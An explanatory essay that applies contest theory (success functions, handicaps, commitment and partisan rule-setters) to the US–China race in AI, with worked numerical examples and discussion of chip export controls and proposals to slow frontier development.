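# Can any actor set the rules of the AI race between states?

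## Contests, handicaps and the designer that contest theory assumes

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover, and in which spending more raises the chance of winning. For example, several managers who want the same senior post may each work long evenings to get it. Only one is promoted, but none of them can recover the time. Similarly, when a government offers a prize for an invention, several laboratories spend money pursuing it, and those that lose do not get their money back. Economists use the same model for lawsuits, lobbying, sport and patent races.

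Somebody usually sets the terms of a contest before the contestants start work, and economists call that person or body the designer. A designer need not treat everyone alike. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, mention governments that favour small firms when awarding public contracts, and colleges that add bonus points to the scores of minority applicants. The competition in artificial intelligence between the United States and China resembles a contest, since two rivals are spending heavily on a lead that only one of them can hold, but it has no obvious designer.

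### The success function

Call the two contestants A, the leader, and B, the follower, and write xA and xB for their efforts, meaning whatever they spend in order to win. A's chance of winning is

xA / (xA + θ·xB)

and B has the remaining chance. This formula is the success function. It works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket, so that the contestant with more tickets is likelier to win but never certain to. The Greek letter θ (theta) is a weight on B's tickets. At θ = 1 a unit of B's effort counts for as much as a unit of A's, and at θ = 2 it counts double. Below 1 it counts for less, and B then carries a handicap.

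Mealem and Nitzan use the same formula in *Discrimination in Contests*, their survey of the ways a designer can favour one side. They note that favouring one side is common in sport, where golf, chess, go, croquet and polo all have handicap systems. A designer can also grant a head start, a fixed bonus that a contestant receives whatever its effort. Fu and Wu prove that a designer who can already choose the weights gets no better result by adding head starts.

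In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest effort is certain to win, and no contestant recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses. Mealem and Nitzan treat this auction as the limiting case of the same formula when each effort is raised to a power that grows without bound.

### A worked example

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to A and 50 to B. The gap can mean that B cares half as much about the prize, or that B cares just as much but pays twice as much for the same progress. Fu and Wu show that the two cases are mathematically equivalent. The second reading is the natural one for a state that has trouble buying chips. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

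Each contestant raises its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For A this means 100·θ·xB / (xA + θ·xB)² = 1, and for B it means 50·θ·xA / (xA + θ·xB)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives xA = 2·xB. A therefore spends twice as much as B whatever the weight θ, because the prize is worth twice as much to A. Substituting this into either equation gives xB = 100·θ / (2 + θ)².

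| Weight θ on B's effort | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal treatment) | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 2 in 3 |
| 2 (levelled) | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 (B favoured too far) | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 1 in 3 |

With equal treatment, A wins two times in three. Doubling the weight of B's effort makes the chances equal, which economists call levelling the field. Both contestants then work harder, and total effort rises by an eighth. Favouring B still more reduces effort again. At θ = 4, where B's effort counts four times as much as A's, both contestants' efforts are back at their original levels and B wins two times in three.

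Levelling the contest lowers A's expected winnings, after subtracting what A spends, from 44.4 to 25, and raises B's from 5.6 to 12.5. A, the stronger contestant, would therefore prefer equal treatment, so a designer who levels the contest needs some power over A.

### Why most of the literature levels the field

The extra effort comes from undoing what economists call the discouragement effect, in which an outmatched contestant gives up and the favourite relaxes in response. In the example at θ = 1, B's best reply rises with A's effort until A's effort reaches 12.5, then falls, and is zero once A's effort is 50 or more. A's best reply, by contrast, rises with B's effort throughout the relevant range. If B cut its effort from 11.1 to 5, A could cut its own from 22.2 to 17.4 and be better off.

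Under equal treatment, total effort falls further as the contestants become more unequal. If B's prize value drops to 10 while A's stays at 100, A's effort is 8.3 and B's is 0.8, for a total of about 9. Weighting B's effort tenfold levels the contest and raises the total to 27.5.

In this model, each contestant's effort equals its prize value times its chance of winning times its chance of losing. For A under equal treatment, that is 100 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 22.2. The product of the two chances is largest when both are one half, so equal odds draw the most effort from both contestants. Each contestant's effort is then a quarter of what the prize is worth to it. Fu and Wu build their general method on a relation of this kind. They let the designer assign the odds directly and then find the weights that produce those odds.

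They also show that the case for equal odds depends on there being only two contestants. If a third contestant, C, joins the example and values the prize at 50, as B does, the most total effort a designer can draw out is 45, with A winning 40 per cent of the time and B and C 30 per cent each. Equal odds of one third would yield slightly less. In some versions of their model the strongest contestant ends up the least likely to win, and the best weights sometimes favour a contestant in the middle of the ranking. The equal-odds rule still holds for a race between two states, but it would need reworking if a third serious contestant appeared.

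### What the designer does, and what it wants

The standard model has two stages. First the designer publicly announces the rule it has chosen. Then the contestants, who know the rule and one another's prize values, choose their efforts at the same time. The designer predicts how much effort each possible weight would produce and picks the weight whose result it likes best. Mealem and Nitzan assume that the designer knows exactly what the prize is worth to each side. Everyone in the model also assumes that the rule will still stand once the efforts are spent, which is one of several conditions that a real designer would have to meet.

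The literature also assumes that, for given odds of winning, more effort never leaves the designer worse off. Mealem and Nitzan's designer maximises total effort, which they treat as its revenue. Fu and Wu allow a wider range of aims. Their designer may want suspense, as the organiser of a sports league does, may want the contestant who values the prize most to win, or may care only about the winner's effort, as a company might when it picks a chief executive. But they keep the same assumption for all of these aims. It is reasonable for a firm, which keeps the work that the losing managers did.

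It is a poor fit for anyone who worries about an AI race. A designer who wants less total racing effort, because racing raises the risk of disaster, would rank the three rows of the table above in reverse. For that designer, the levelled contest that the textbook recommends is the worst of the three.

### The race between states

The main contestants are the United States and China. Treating each as a single contestant is a simplification, since private laboratories do most of the spending and compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Still, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models four to fourteen months behind and seven on average.

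More recent estimates are close to that average. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. In May, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had judged that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. The lag may be shorter on hacking tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

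Single scores give a more confusing picture. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On another index, the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46 to 47, which is 11 or 12 points, or about a fifth, behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on attacking a simulated company network, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. A lag of six to nine months is the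 most defensible summary, though any one release can shift it for a few weeks.

A lag in months is also awkward to use in a success function, which treats the two efforts as separate, because here they are partly linked. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one's outputs). To that extent, American effort raises China's score too, and an American slowdown would also slow China. How much it would slow China is uncertain, and tilmanr and Schaeffer think this is a better question than how large the gap is today.

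### Effort, compute and safety

A state's effort is its investment in AI capability through researchers, data, software and above all compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. Anthropic is an American laboratory with an interest in keeping Chinese rivals behind, but Wang, who does not sell AI models, also names compute as China's one giant constraint. He estimates that American compute capacity is roughly seven times China's.

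Compute is also the input that an outsider can most easily restrict, because part of it is a physical good that few suppliers can make. Ideas are harder to restrict. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly note that a thief who steals the code of a cyberweapon has the weapon, while one who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs the materials and the factory. The bottleneck in compute is chips. Electricity does not constrain China, which by Wang's figures has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. He expects China's home-made chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

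In the textbook contest, effort only uses up the contestants' resources, but in a technology race it can also be dangerous, and Stafford and colleagues build their model around that difference. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology, which would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or go ahead with either a more capable version or a safer one that it understands better. Choosing the more capable version improves a state's odds of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

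Stafford and colleagues find the same trade-off in the Cold War. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not stop them. He knew that this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

The outcome in their model depends on how far behind the laggard is and on how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be, which they call enmity. A laggard with little chance of winning holds back, much as B does in the worked example. A laggard that is close enough to win, but only by taking risks, will take them if enmity is high, and may push the leader into taking more risks as well. In that situation the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, but with milder enmity it rises. Better safety research can also raise the total risk, because a state that thinks a technology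 has become safer may deploy a more dangerous version of it. Past a certain level of safety, this effect disappears and further improvements reduce the total risk.

These results don't prove that the present race is crowding out safety work, since they come from a model and the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured. But a lag of six to nine months looks more like the position of a laggard who can still win than of one who has given up. ABC News describes the two countries racing to build ever more powerful models while voicing concerns about AI, and cites a warning from China's state security minister about its threat to the country's political security and its use in hacking.

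A firm whose managers cut corners to win a promotion could change the rules of the promotion, and the managers would have to accept them or leave. No authority has that power over the United States and China. The nearest thing to a rule in their race is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, but the United States is itself a contestant, so in effect contestant A is choosing the weight on contestant B's effort.

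## Five conditions to check before calling an actor a contest designer

The theorems of contest theory apply only to a designer that meets five conditions. The United States can put a weight on a rival's effort through its chip restrictions, but that power alone does not make it a designer. An actor that fails one of the conditions may still affect the race, but its actions may not have the results that the theorems describe.

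| Condition | What has to be true | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The actor does not care who wins, or everyone knows whom it prefers | The rule names a country instead of a position such as "the follower", or officials give conflicting reasons for it |
| Instrument | The actor controls something that changes the chance of winning for a given effort, and contestants cannot replace or undo it | The handicapped contestant's progress per unit of spending recovers while the rule still stands |
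| Information | The actor can observe strength, effort and compliance | Outsiders discover violations first, or one new release overturns the actor's estimate of a contestant |
| Commitment | The actor moves first and keeps the rule when breaking it would pay | The rule changes after the contestants have spent, or exceptions go to whoever offers something in return |
| Coverage | No contestant can leave for another contest or impose rules of its own | A contestant withdraws, or answers with restrictions of its own |

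### Objective

Fu and Wu let the designer's payoff depend on the efforts, the chances of winning and the prize values. For two contestants, one version of their formula is

total effort + ψ·(pA·vA + pB·vB) − γ·[(pA − ½)² + (pB − ½)²]

where pA and pB are the chances of winning and vA and vB the prize values. The weight ψ (psi) measures how much the designer wants the prize to go to whoever values it most, and γ (gamma) how much it dislikes a predictable result. With both at zero, only total effort counts.

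A designer with this payoff cares how the chances of winning are distributed but is still neutral. If the two contestants swapped efforts, chances and prize values, the designer's payoff would stay the same. The designer may want the stronger contestant to win, but it can't favour A just for being A. Fu and Wu need this condition for their exclusion principle, which holds that a designer who drops contestants always starts with the weakest. A designer with a favourite might keep a weak contestant and drop a strong one.

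The proof that head starts are useless depends on Fu and Wu's other assumption, that more effort never hurts the designer. They take any rule that includes a head start, remove the bonus, and adjust the contestant's weight so that the odds stay the same. The contestant now has to earn through effort what the bonus used to give it, so its effort rises and the designer is no worse off.

Under the theorem, a head start is no use for raising effort, but a safety-minded designer can use one to lower it. In the running example under equal treatment, giving A a head start of 10 cuts A's effort from 22.2 to 12.2. B's effort stays at 11.1, so total effort drops from 33.3 to 23.3, and A still wins two times in three.

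Fu and Wu identify a case that breaks the assumption that the designer wants more effort. Suppose the designer cares partly about total effort and partly about the contestants' winnings after costs. Each unit of effort adds to the first and subtracts from the second, so more effort leaves the designer worse off once the winnings carry more than half the weight. An international body that cared mainly about the welfare of the competing states would be in this position even if it had no view on safety. If it cared only about their welfare, it would not hold a contest at all. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a lobbying model by Epstein and Nitzan in which a government that cares only about the welfare of two interest groups gives the decision to the group with more at stake.

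It is enough for the designer's preference to be known, because if the designer announces a rule and keeps it, the contestants need to know only the rule. They have to consider the designer's wishes when they doubt that the rule will last. Fu and Wu prove that suitable weights can produce any odds, whatever the designer's objective. A partisan designer can therefore use weights just as a neutral one can, though the rule it would choose has to be calculated separately.

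### Instrument

In the running example, A's chance of winning is 2 / (2 + θ), so each value of θ gives one set of odds. To make A win nine times in ten, the designer sets θ at about 0.22. If effort means money spent, doubling the price of everything B must buy has the same effect as halving θ.

In a contest between two states, only the ratio of their weights affects the result, so an actor who can influence just one state has as much control over the odds as an actor who can influence both. This does not hold with three serious contestants, because a weight on one of them cannot set the odds between the other two.

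A handicap also cannot make the weaker of two contestants give up. Fu and Wu point out that it can drive a contestant out only when there are at least three. If B spent nothing, A could win with a trivial effort, and then a small effort by B would be worthwhile. In the model, B keeps spending at any weight above zero.

These results assume that the weight the designer sets is the weight that applies. Suppose a designer sets θ at 0.2, expecting A to win 91 per cent of the time instead of 67. If leakage and home-made substitutes restore half of what the rule took from B, the effective weight is 0.6 and A wins 77 per cent of the time. More than half of the intended gain is lost, although the rule is still in force.

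Some contests have no such weight to set. Jia and colleagues distinguish contests designed by a prize-giver from settings in which the same formulas arise without a designer. One of their examples is a model by Baye and Hoppe, in which firms pay for independent research trials and the firm with the best idea wins a patent. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the trials, as in the raffle, but nobody chose that rule. The race between states looks more like this patent race than like a promotion contest. An outsider can influence such a race only if it can affect how many trials a contestant's money buys.

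### Information

To level the contest in the running example, a designer sets θ to A's prize value divided by B's. A designer who wrongly believed that B valued the prize at 25 instead of 50 would set θ at 4, which favours B too much and draws out no more effort than equal treatment. The designer also needs to observe compliance, because otherwise it cannot know how far the effective weight is from the one it announced.

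Contestants misjudge each other too, and this can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose how much of their research capability to give up for safety. The capability a state keeps is its performance, and better performance raises its chance of winning. The winner then deploys the technology, and a disaster that hits both states is more likely if the winner chose less safety.

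In the model, the danger of the race depends on what each state knows about its own capability and its rival's. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. When each knows only its own, a weak state takes the biggest risks because it expects its rival to be ahead. When both capabilities are public, states cut corners on safety if they are close and compete less if they are far apart.

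Whether public knowledge makes things worse overall depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory. In their illustration, where enmity between the states is high, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous case once decisiveness passes about 6. At that level, a state that leads by 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, wins about 65 per cent of the time.

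Their main historical case is the missile gap. In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Similarly, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

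The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it had corrected its mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues also choose one historical race to illustrate each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private), which does not test the model.

Still, their results suggest that a designer cannot always calm a race by publishing what it knows. Figures that show a wide gap should help, but figures that show a narrow one may do harm if a small lead is decisive. The economist Marco Serena reaches the related conclusion that a designer who knows the contestants' strengths and wants to stimulate effort should commit in advance to revealing them if both contestants are strong and concealing them otherwise. A designer who fears racing would have reason to conceal the strengths when both contestants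 are strong.

### Commitment

The two-stage model works only if the contestants believe the announcement. Suppose the designer announces θ = 2 in the running example, and the contestants believe it and spend 25 and 12.5. Once they have spent, the designer gains nothing more by keeping the rule. If the designer would rather see A win, it can drop the rule and count the efforts equally. But contestants who expect this will spend 22.2 and 11.1 from the start, as though the designer had announced nothing.

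Corchon and Dahm (2011), in *Welfare maximizing contest success functions when the planner cannot commit*, study an organiser that picks the winner after the contestants have spent their effort and cannot commit to a success function beforehand. An organiser that maximised its expected gain would give the prize to whichever contestant it preferred, and would leave the choice to chance only if it were indifferent. Corchon and Dahm allow a wider range of attitudes and ask which odds of winning an organiser that cannot commit could justify choosing. Different aims and attitudes lead to different success functions, some of them similar to the standard ones.

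Jia and colleagues describe an earlier model by the same two economists that shows more simply how a formula can appear without a promise. The organiser has a private taste t, a number between 0 and 1, which the contestants cannot see and which is equally likely to take any value. It values a win by A at (1 − t)·xA and a win by B at t·θ·xB, and it picks the higher of the two. A therefore wins whenever t is below

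xA / (xA + θ·xB)

and because every value of t is equally likely, this fraction is also A's chance of winning. It is the success function of the running example, and the organiser has announced no rule and kept none. If the taste is added to each contestant's effort instead of multiplying it, A's chance depends on the difference between the two efforts and no longer on their ratio. With more than two contestants, the method does not in general reproduce the usual formulas.

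So if spending improves the odds smoothly, as it seems to in AI, that is no evidence that anyone has committed to a rule. In this model, the weight θ describes the organiser's leanings, which the contestants have to guess, and is no longer a setting the organiser chose in order to change their behaviour.

Jia and colleagues note that both this model and the standard theory of contest design assume that the contestants' efforts benefit the person who decides. That assumption is natural when the efforts are bribes, but an outside body gains little from either state's training runs, so without a commitment it would have no particular reason to reward them.

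Commitment also involves timing. A rule introduced after a state has built its data centres can't change the decision to build them. It can change later decisions only if the state expects the rule to last, and Washington has given states reason to doubt that by reversing parts of its chip policy.

### Coverage

Fu and Wu fix the list of contestants at the start and give one designer control of all the weights. A contestant that dislikes the terms can spend nothing, but it cannot move to another contest.

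The option to leave matters most for the stronger contestant, which loses when the designer levels the contest. In the running example, A's winnings after costs are 100 times the square of its chance of winning. If A could leave and net 36 elsewhere, the designer could not push A's chance below 60 per cent without A leaving. For a state, leaving might mean withdrawing from an agreement or continuing in secret outside it. The better that alternative is, the less a designer can lower the leader's chance of winning.

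A contestant may also stay in the contest and make its own rules. If A halves the weight on B's effort and B then finds a way to halve the weight on A's, the ratio of the weights and the odds of winning return to where they started. Both states put in as much effort as they would have under equal treatment but make half as much progress. Neither state designed that outcome, though someone worried about the speed of the race might welcome it.

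### Four roles that are easy to confuse

A neutral designer stands outside the contest and does not care who wins. A partisan designer also stands outside but prefers one contestant. A rule-setting contestant competes for the prize and can also change the rules that bind its rival. A contestant may also commit its own effort before its rival chooses. This can look like setting the terms of the race, but it changes no rule.

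A contest designer must be able to change the odds even when both contestants' efforts stay fixed. An actor that cannot do this is not a designer, however influential it is. If it can, the next question is whether it is competing for the prize itself. If it is not, its neutrality can be tested by imagining that the two contestants swapped strengths. A neutral designer would swap the weights too, because its rule depends on who is ahead, while a partisan designer would keep helping the same side.

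| Role | Can change the odds with efforts fixed | Competes for the prize | Would exchange the weights if the contestants exchanged strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral designer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partisan designer | Yes | No | No |
| Rule-setting contestant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contestant who commits first | No | Yes | Has no weights to exchange |

The idea of a contestant who commits first comes from Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987). Dixit found that between two unequal contestants, a favourite that commits first spends more than it would if both chose at once, and an underdog that commits first spends less. With several contestants, any one of them spends more if it commits first, provided that none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite.

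In the running example, the order in which A and B commit changes total effort even though the formula treats them equally throughout (θ = 1). If they choose at the same time, total effort is 33.3. If A commits first, its best choice is to spend 50, and B's best reply is to spend nothing. Total effort rises to 50, and A nets 50 instead of 44.4. If B commits first, it spends 6.25 instead of 11.1, and A reduces its spending to 18.75. Total effort falls to 25, and both contestants end up better off than if they had chosen at the same time.

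Shogren and Baik (1992) tested this behaviour in an experiment in *Favorites and Underdogs*, and the results partly matched the prediction. Favourites who moved first did overspend, underdogs often chose the best reply, and the contestants together used up significantly more of the prize.

A government can play two of these roles at once. Announcing a large data centre programme that would be costly to abandon commits effort, which may discourage a rival without changing what the rival's money buys. Restricting the rival's access to chips changes a rule. The two policies can have opposite effects on racing. In the example, total effort starts at 33.3. A's early commitment raises it by half, while a handicap that halves the weight on B's effort lowers it to 24.

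The line between a partisan designer and a rule-setting contestant is harder to see from outside, since both favour the same side. A country that sells chipmaking machines and hopes for an American win, but builds no frontier models itself, would be a partisan designer. It does not pay for the American effort. The United States is a rule-setting contestant and does pay for that effort, so a handicap on China benefits it twice, by improving its odds and by lowering its spending. In the running example, A's net winnings rise with every cut in θ, including a cut made after B has made its effort. If A offers to lift a handicap in return for restraint by B, it will be tempted to put the handicap back once B has held back, and B has good reason to expect this.

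## Working out the rule a partisan designer would choose

A contestant that writes the rules wants the weight on its rival's effort to be as low as possible. An outside designer that prefers A, whether or not it also worries about racing, has more to consider, so it needs to know how the contest turns out at every weight.

### The outcome at any weight

The method of the worked example carries over to any pair of prize values. With vA and vB in place of 100 and 50, its two equations give vA·xB = vB·xA, so the contestants spend in proportion to what the prize is worth to them. Putting that ratio into the success function gives A's chance of winning,

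vA / (vA + θ·vB)

and adding up the two efforts gives total effort,

(vA + vB)·θ·vA·vB / (vA + θ·vB)²

If p is A's chance of winning, total effort is (vA + vB)·p·(1 − p), A's winnings after costs are vA·p², and B's are vB·(1 − p)². In the running example, these are 150·p·(1 − p), 100·p² and 50·(1 − p)².

Suppose the designer sets θ at 0.5, so B's effort counts half as much as A's. A then wins 80 per cent of the time. A spends 16 and B spends 8, a total of 24, compared with 33.3 under equal treatment. A's winnings after costs rise from 44.4 to 64, and B's fall from 5.6 to 2.

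At θ = 8 the efforts are the same, 16 and 8, but B wins 80 per cent of the time. B nets 32 and A nets 4. The efforts match because p·(1 − p) has the same value when the two contestants swap their chances of winning. In this example, the weights θ and 4/θ always produce the same efforts with the odds reversed, so someone who saw only the spending figures could not tell which of the two rules was in force.

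### Four objectives

| What the designer wants | Weight it would choose | Choice between θ = 0.5 and θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| More total effort | 2 | Indifferent |
| Less total effort | As near to 0 as it can get, or as high | Indifferent |
| The highest winnings for A | As near to 0 as it can get | 0.5, where A nets 64 instead of 4 |
| Less effort, with some preference for A | As near to 0 as it can get | 0.5 |

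A designer who wants more effort levels the contest, as in the textbook. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests*, find that offsetting the difference between the two players always maximises their total effort, even when the designer also decides who learns how much the prize is worth. A designer who cares about the winner's effort instead may do better to give one player private information and favour the other in the scoring.

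A designer who wants less effort has no single best weight, because effort shrinks towards zero both as θ approaches 0 and as θ grows without limit. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Gordon Tullock, the economist this kind of contest is named after, proposed cutting wasteful lobbying by reducing the number of contestants, making extra effort cost more, or tilting the contest in advance towards a designated winner. A designer who only wants to save effort could favour either contestant.

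A mixed objective needs a number for how much the designer cares who wins. Let g be the extra racing effort it would put up with to turn a certain defeat for A into a certain victory. Its payoff is then

g·p − 150·p·(1 − p)

The payoff is U-shaped in p, so the best choice is always at one end. The payoff is g at p = 1 and zero at p = 0. A designer who can reach both ends will therefore choose p = 1 if it prefers A even slightly.

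Real designers can't do that, so the result depends on how far each instrument can move θ. Suppose leakage keeps θ from going below 0.8, while the designer could raise it as high as 8 by helping B. At 0.8, A wins 71 per cent of the time and total effort is 30.6. At 8, total effort is 24. A designer with g below about 13 would favour B, even though it prefers A, because helping B reduces total effort more. A designer with a larger g would choose 0.8 and accept the higher effort.

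Even a designer who cannot treat the contestants differently can help the stronger one by changing the contest's accuracy, meaning how reliably the larger effort wins. A rule may therefore favor one country without naming any. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022) shows that a designer who wants the strong player to win should make the contest accurate enough to behave like an all-pay auction, while a designer who wants the players to exert effort should choose a different level of accuracy.

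### A handicap presented as a safety measure

A safety-minded designer is indifferent between θ = 0.5 and θ = 8, while a partisan of A prefers 0.5. Both prefer 0.5 to equal treatment, which gives a partisan leader a convenient argument. A can truthfully say that halving the weight on B's effort cuts total effort by 28 per cent, though it would want the rule even without that reduction.

An argument of this kind drew much attention in September 2026. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the same essay urged the US government to refuse China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to get tougher on smugglers and on the remote use of foreign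 data centres. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection, that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the commercial race.

A party can benefit from a rule it asks for and still be sincere about its reason. It helps to ask separately whether the handicap would reduce racing and whether the party would still want it if it brought no advantage.

In this model, a handicap on the likely loser always lowers total effort, but a handicap on the favourite raises it at first because it levels the contest. If B could impose a rule on A, total effort would climb until A's effort counted for half, and would fall below its starting point only once A's effort counted for less than a quarter. A follower would therefore be wrong to claim that a moderate handicap on the leader calms the race, at least if calming the race means less total effort.

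That qualification matters because spending and progress can diverge. A handicap that makes a contestant's money buy less reduces progress directly, and progress may be what creates the danger. The table compares three rules by both measures. Under equal treatment, both totals are 33.3.

| Rule | Total spending | Total progress | A's chance of winning | A's net winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's money buys half as much | 24 | 20 | 4 in 5 | 64 |
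| A's money buys half as much | 37.5 | 25 | 1 in 2 | 25 |
| Both contestants' money buys half as much | 33.3 | 16.7 | 2 in 3 | 44.4 |

The rule that binds both sides slows progress the most and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. This suggests a fairer test of sincerity than asking a leader to accept defeat. A leader who mainly worries that progress is too fast should prefer that rule when it is available. A leader who rejects it for the handicap on B gives up some safety (20 units of progress instead of 16.7) and gains 19.6 in winnings, so it would be false to call that choice a safety measure.

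The leader may reply that it can't have the two-sided rule because it has no way to bind its rival. In that case, the evidence is how it uses its advantage. At θ = 0.5, total effort falls by 9.3 units, and 6.2 of those come from A, which reduces its effort because its lead is safer. If A restricts B but keeps spending as before, B may still cut back, but A's 6.2-unit reduction doesn't happen.

Amodei described this use of the lead in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He argued that export controls could create a margin over China, and that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that making its systems safe. He added that the plan might be futile. The margin today is closer to six to nine months, and a quarter of that is six to ten weeks. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training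 its next model by at least six weeks, the bottom of that range, to work on security and alignment. This is some evidence that a leader will spend part of its lead on caution, but it is one company's decision, and a company that delays may lose ground to an American competitor instead of a Chinese one.

Anthropic is also open about who it wants to win, describing the task as deciding not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Someone can hold that view on safety grounds, believing that the rival would be more reckless with a lead. That claim is about how each side would behave after winning rather than how much they race, and it needs evidence about that behavior.

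Outsiders may find it hard to tell sabotage from punishment. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of research on contestants who damage their rivals, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) distinguish the two by motive. A saboteur expects a material gain, while someone who punishes is usually enforcing a norm. But they observe that where the norm is subjective, a powerful party can bend it in its own favour, and the two become indistinguishable. Standards for safe AI are still unsettled enough for this to be a problem.

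### What a handicap costs the side that imposes it

So far the rule has cost A nothing, but in practice a country that refuses to sell something loses the sales. Suppose a complete handicap would cost A 45, and a partial one proportionally less. With θ close to zero, A nets about 55, which is more than the 44.4 it gets without a rule. With θ at 0.5, it nets 64 − 22.5 = 41.5, which is less than it gets without one.

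Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 adds 19.6 to A's winnings, and cutting it from 0.5 to zero adds another 36. Because the second cut adds more than the first, A should go as far as it can or not start at all when costs rise in proportion to the handicap. A handicap that would be worth imposing if it were tight can leave A worse off if it leaks, so a leader who overestimates its control over supply will impose rules that it shouldn't.

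Lost sales can also hurt A's own performance if the revenue would have funded research. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the odds, so A still gains as long as the rule cuts B's weight by a larger percentage than A's. If a rule halves the weight on B's effort and also cuts A's by a tenth, A nets 61, compared with 64 if A's weight were unchanged.

The evidence on this point is mixed, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects some of it. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch warned in 2024 that chip controls can weaken American firms by cutting the revenue that funds their research. One set of restrictions was expected to reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's sales by 8 billion dollars in a single quarter. A study of thirty firms by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no harm to innovation. The finding on innovation matters more for the contest,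 because losing revenue that would have gone to shareholders costs A money but doesn't change its odds.

A partisan designer outside the contest has different costs and may also earn income from its partisanship. Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2021), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, model a policymaker who can set a minimum technical standard that only the leading firm can meet. The standard shuts the trailing firm out of the market, and the leader gives the policymaker a share of the extra profit. The policymaker doesn't protect the leader for ever, because a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer needs protection and stops paying for it. The policymaker therefore lifts the standard once the gap grows too wide, hoping that the follower will catch up and make protection valuable again. The leader foresees this and stops investing just short of the point where it would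 lose its protection.

In the running example, excluding B altogether is worth up to 55.6 to A when B's prize value is 50. If B's prize value were only 10, exclusion would be worth no more than 17.4, because A would already net 82.6 under equal treatment. An outsider that sells its favour therefore benefits from a close race, even though it has picked a side. The policymaker in this model wants payment and doesn't care which firm provides it, so a state that backs A out of alliance or conviction may behave differently.

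### When there are more than two states

With two contestants, any chance of winning that B loses goes to A, but a third contestant takes some of it without contributing anything to the rule change. In the earlier case where C joins and values the prize at 50, as B does, equal treatment gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and B and C 20 per cent each. If A halves the weight on B's effort, competing is no longer worthwhile for B, so it drops out. A's chance rises to 67 per cent and C's to 33. C gains twice as much as A, although only A used resources to change the rule.

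In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000), Konrad concludes that sabotage in lobbying contests also benefits rivals who take no part in it, so it becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows. A handicap that one contestant imposes on another is sabotage in this sense. The incentive is strongest when there are two contestants, and the present race is close to that. If a third state came within reach of the frontier, each state would have reason to wait for another to restrict their common rival.

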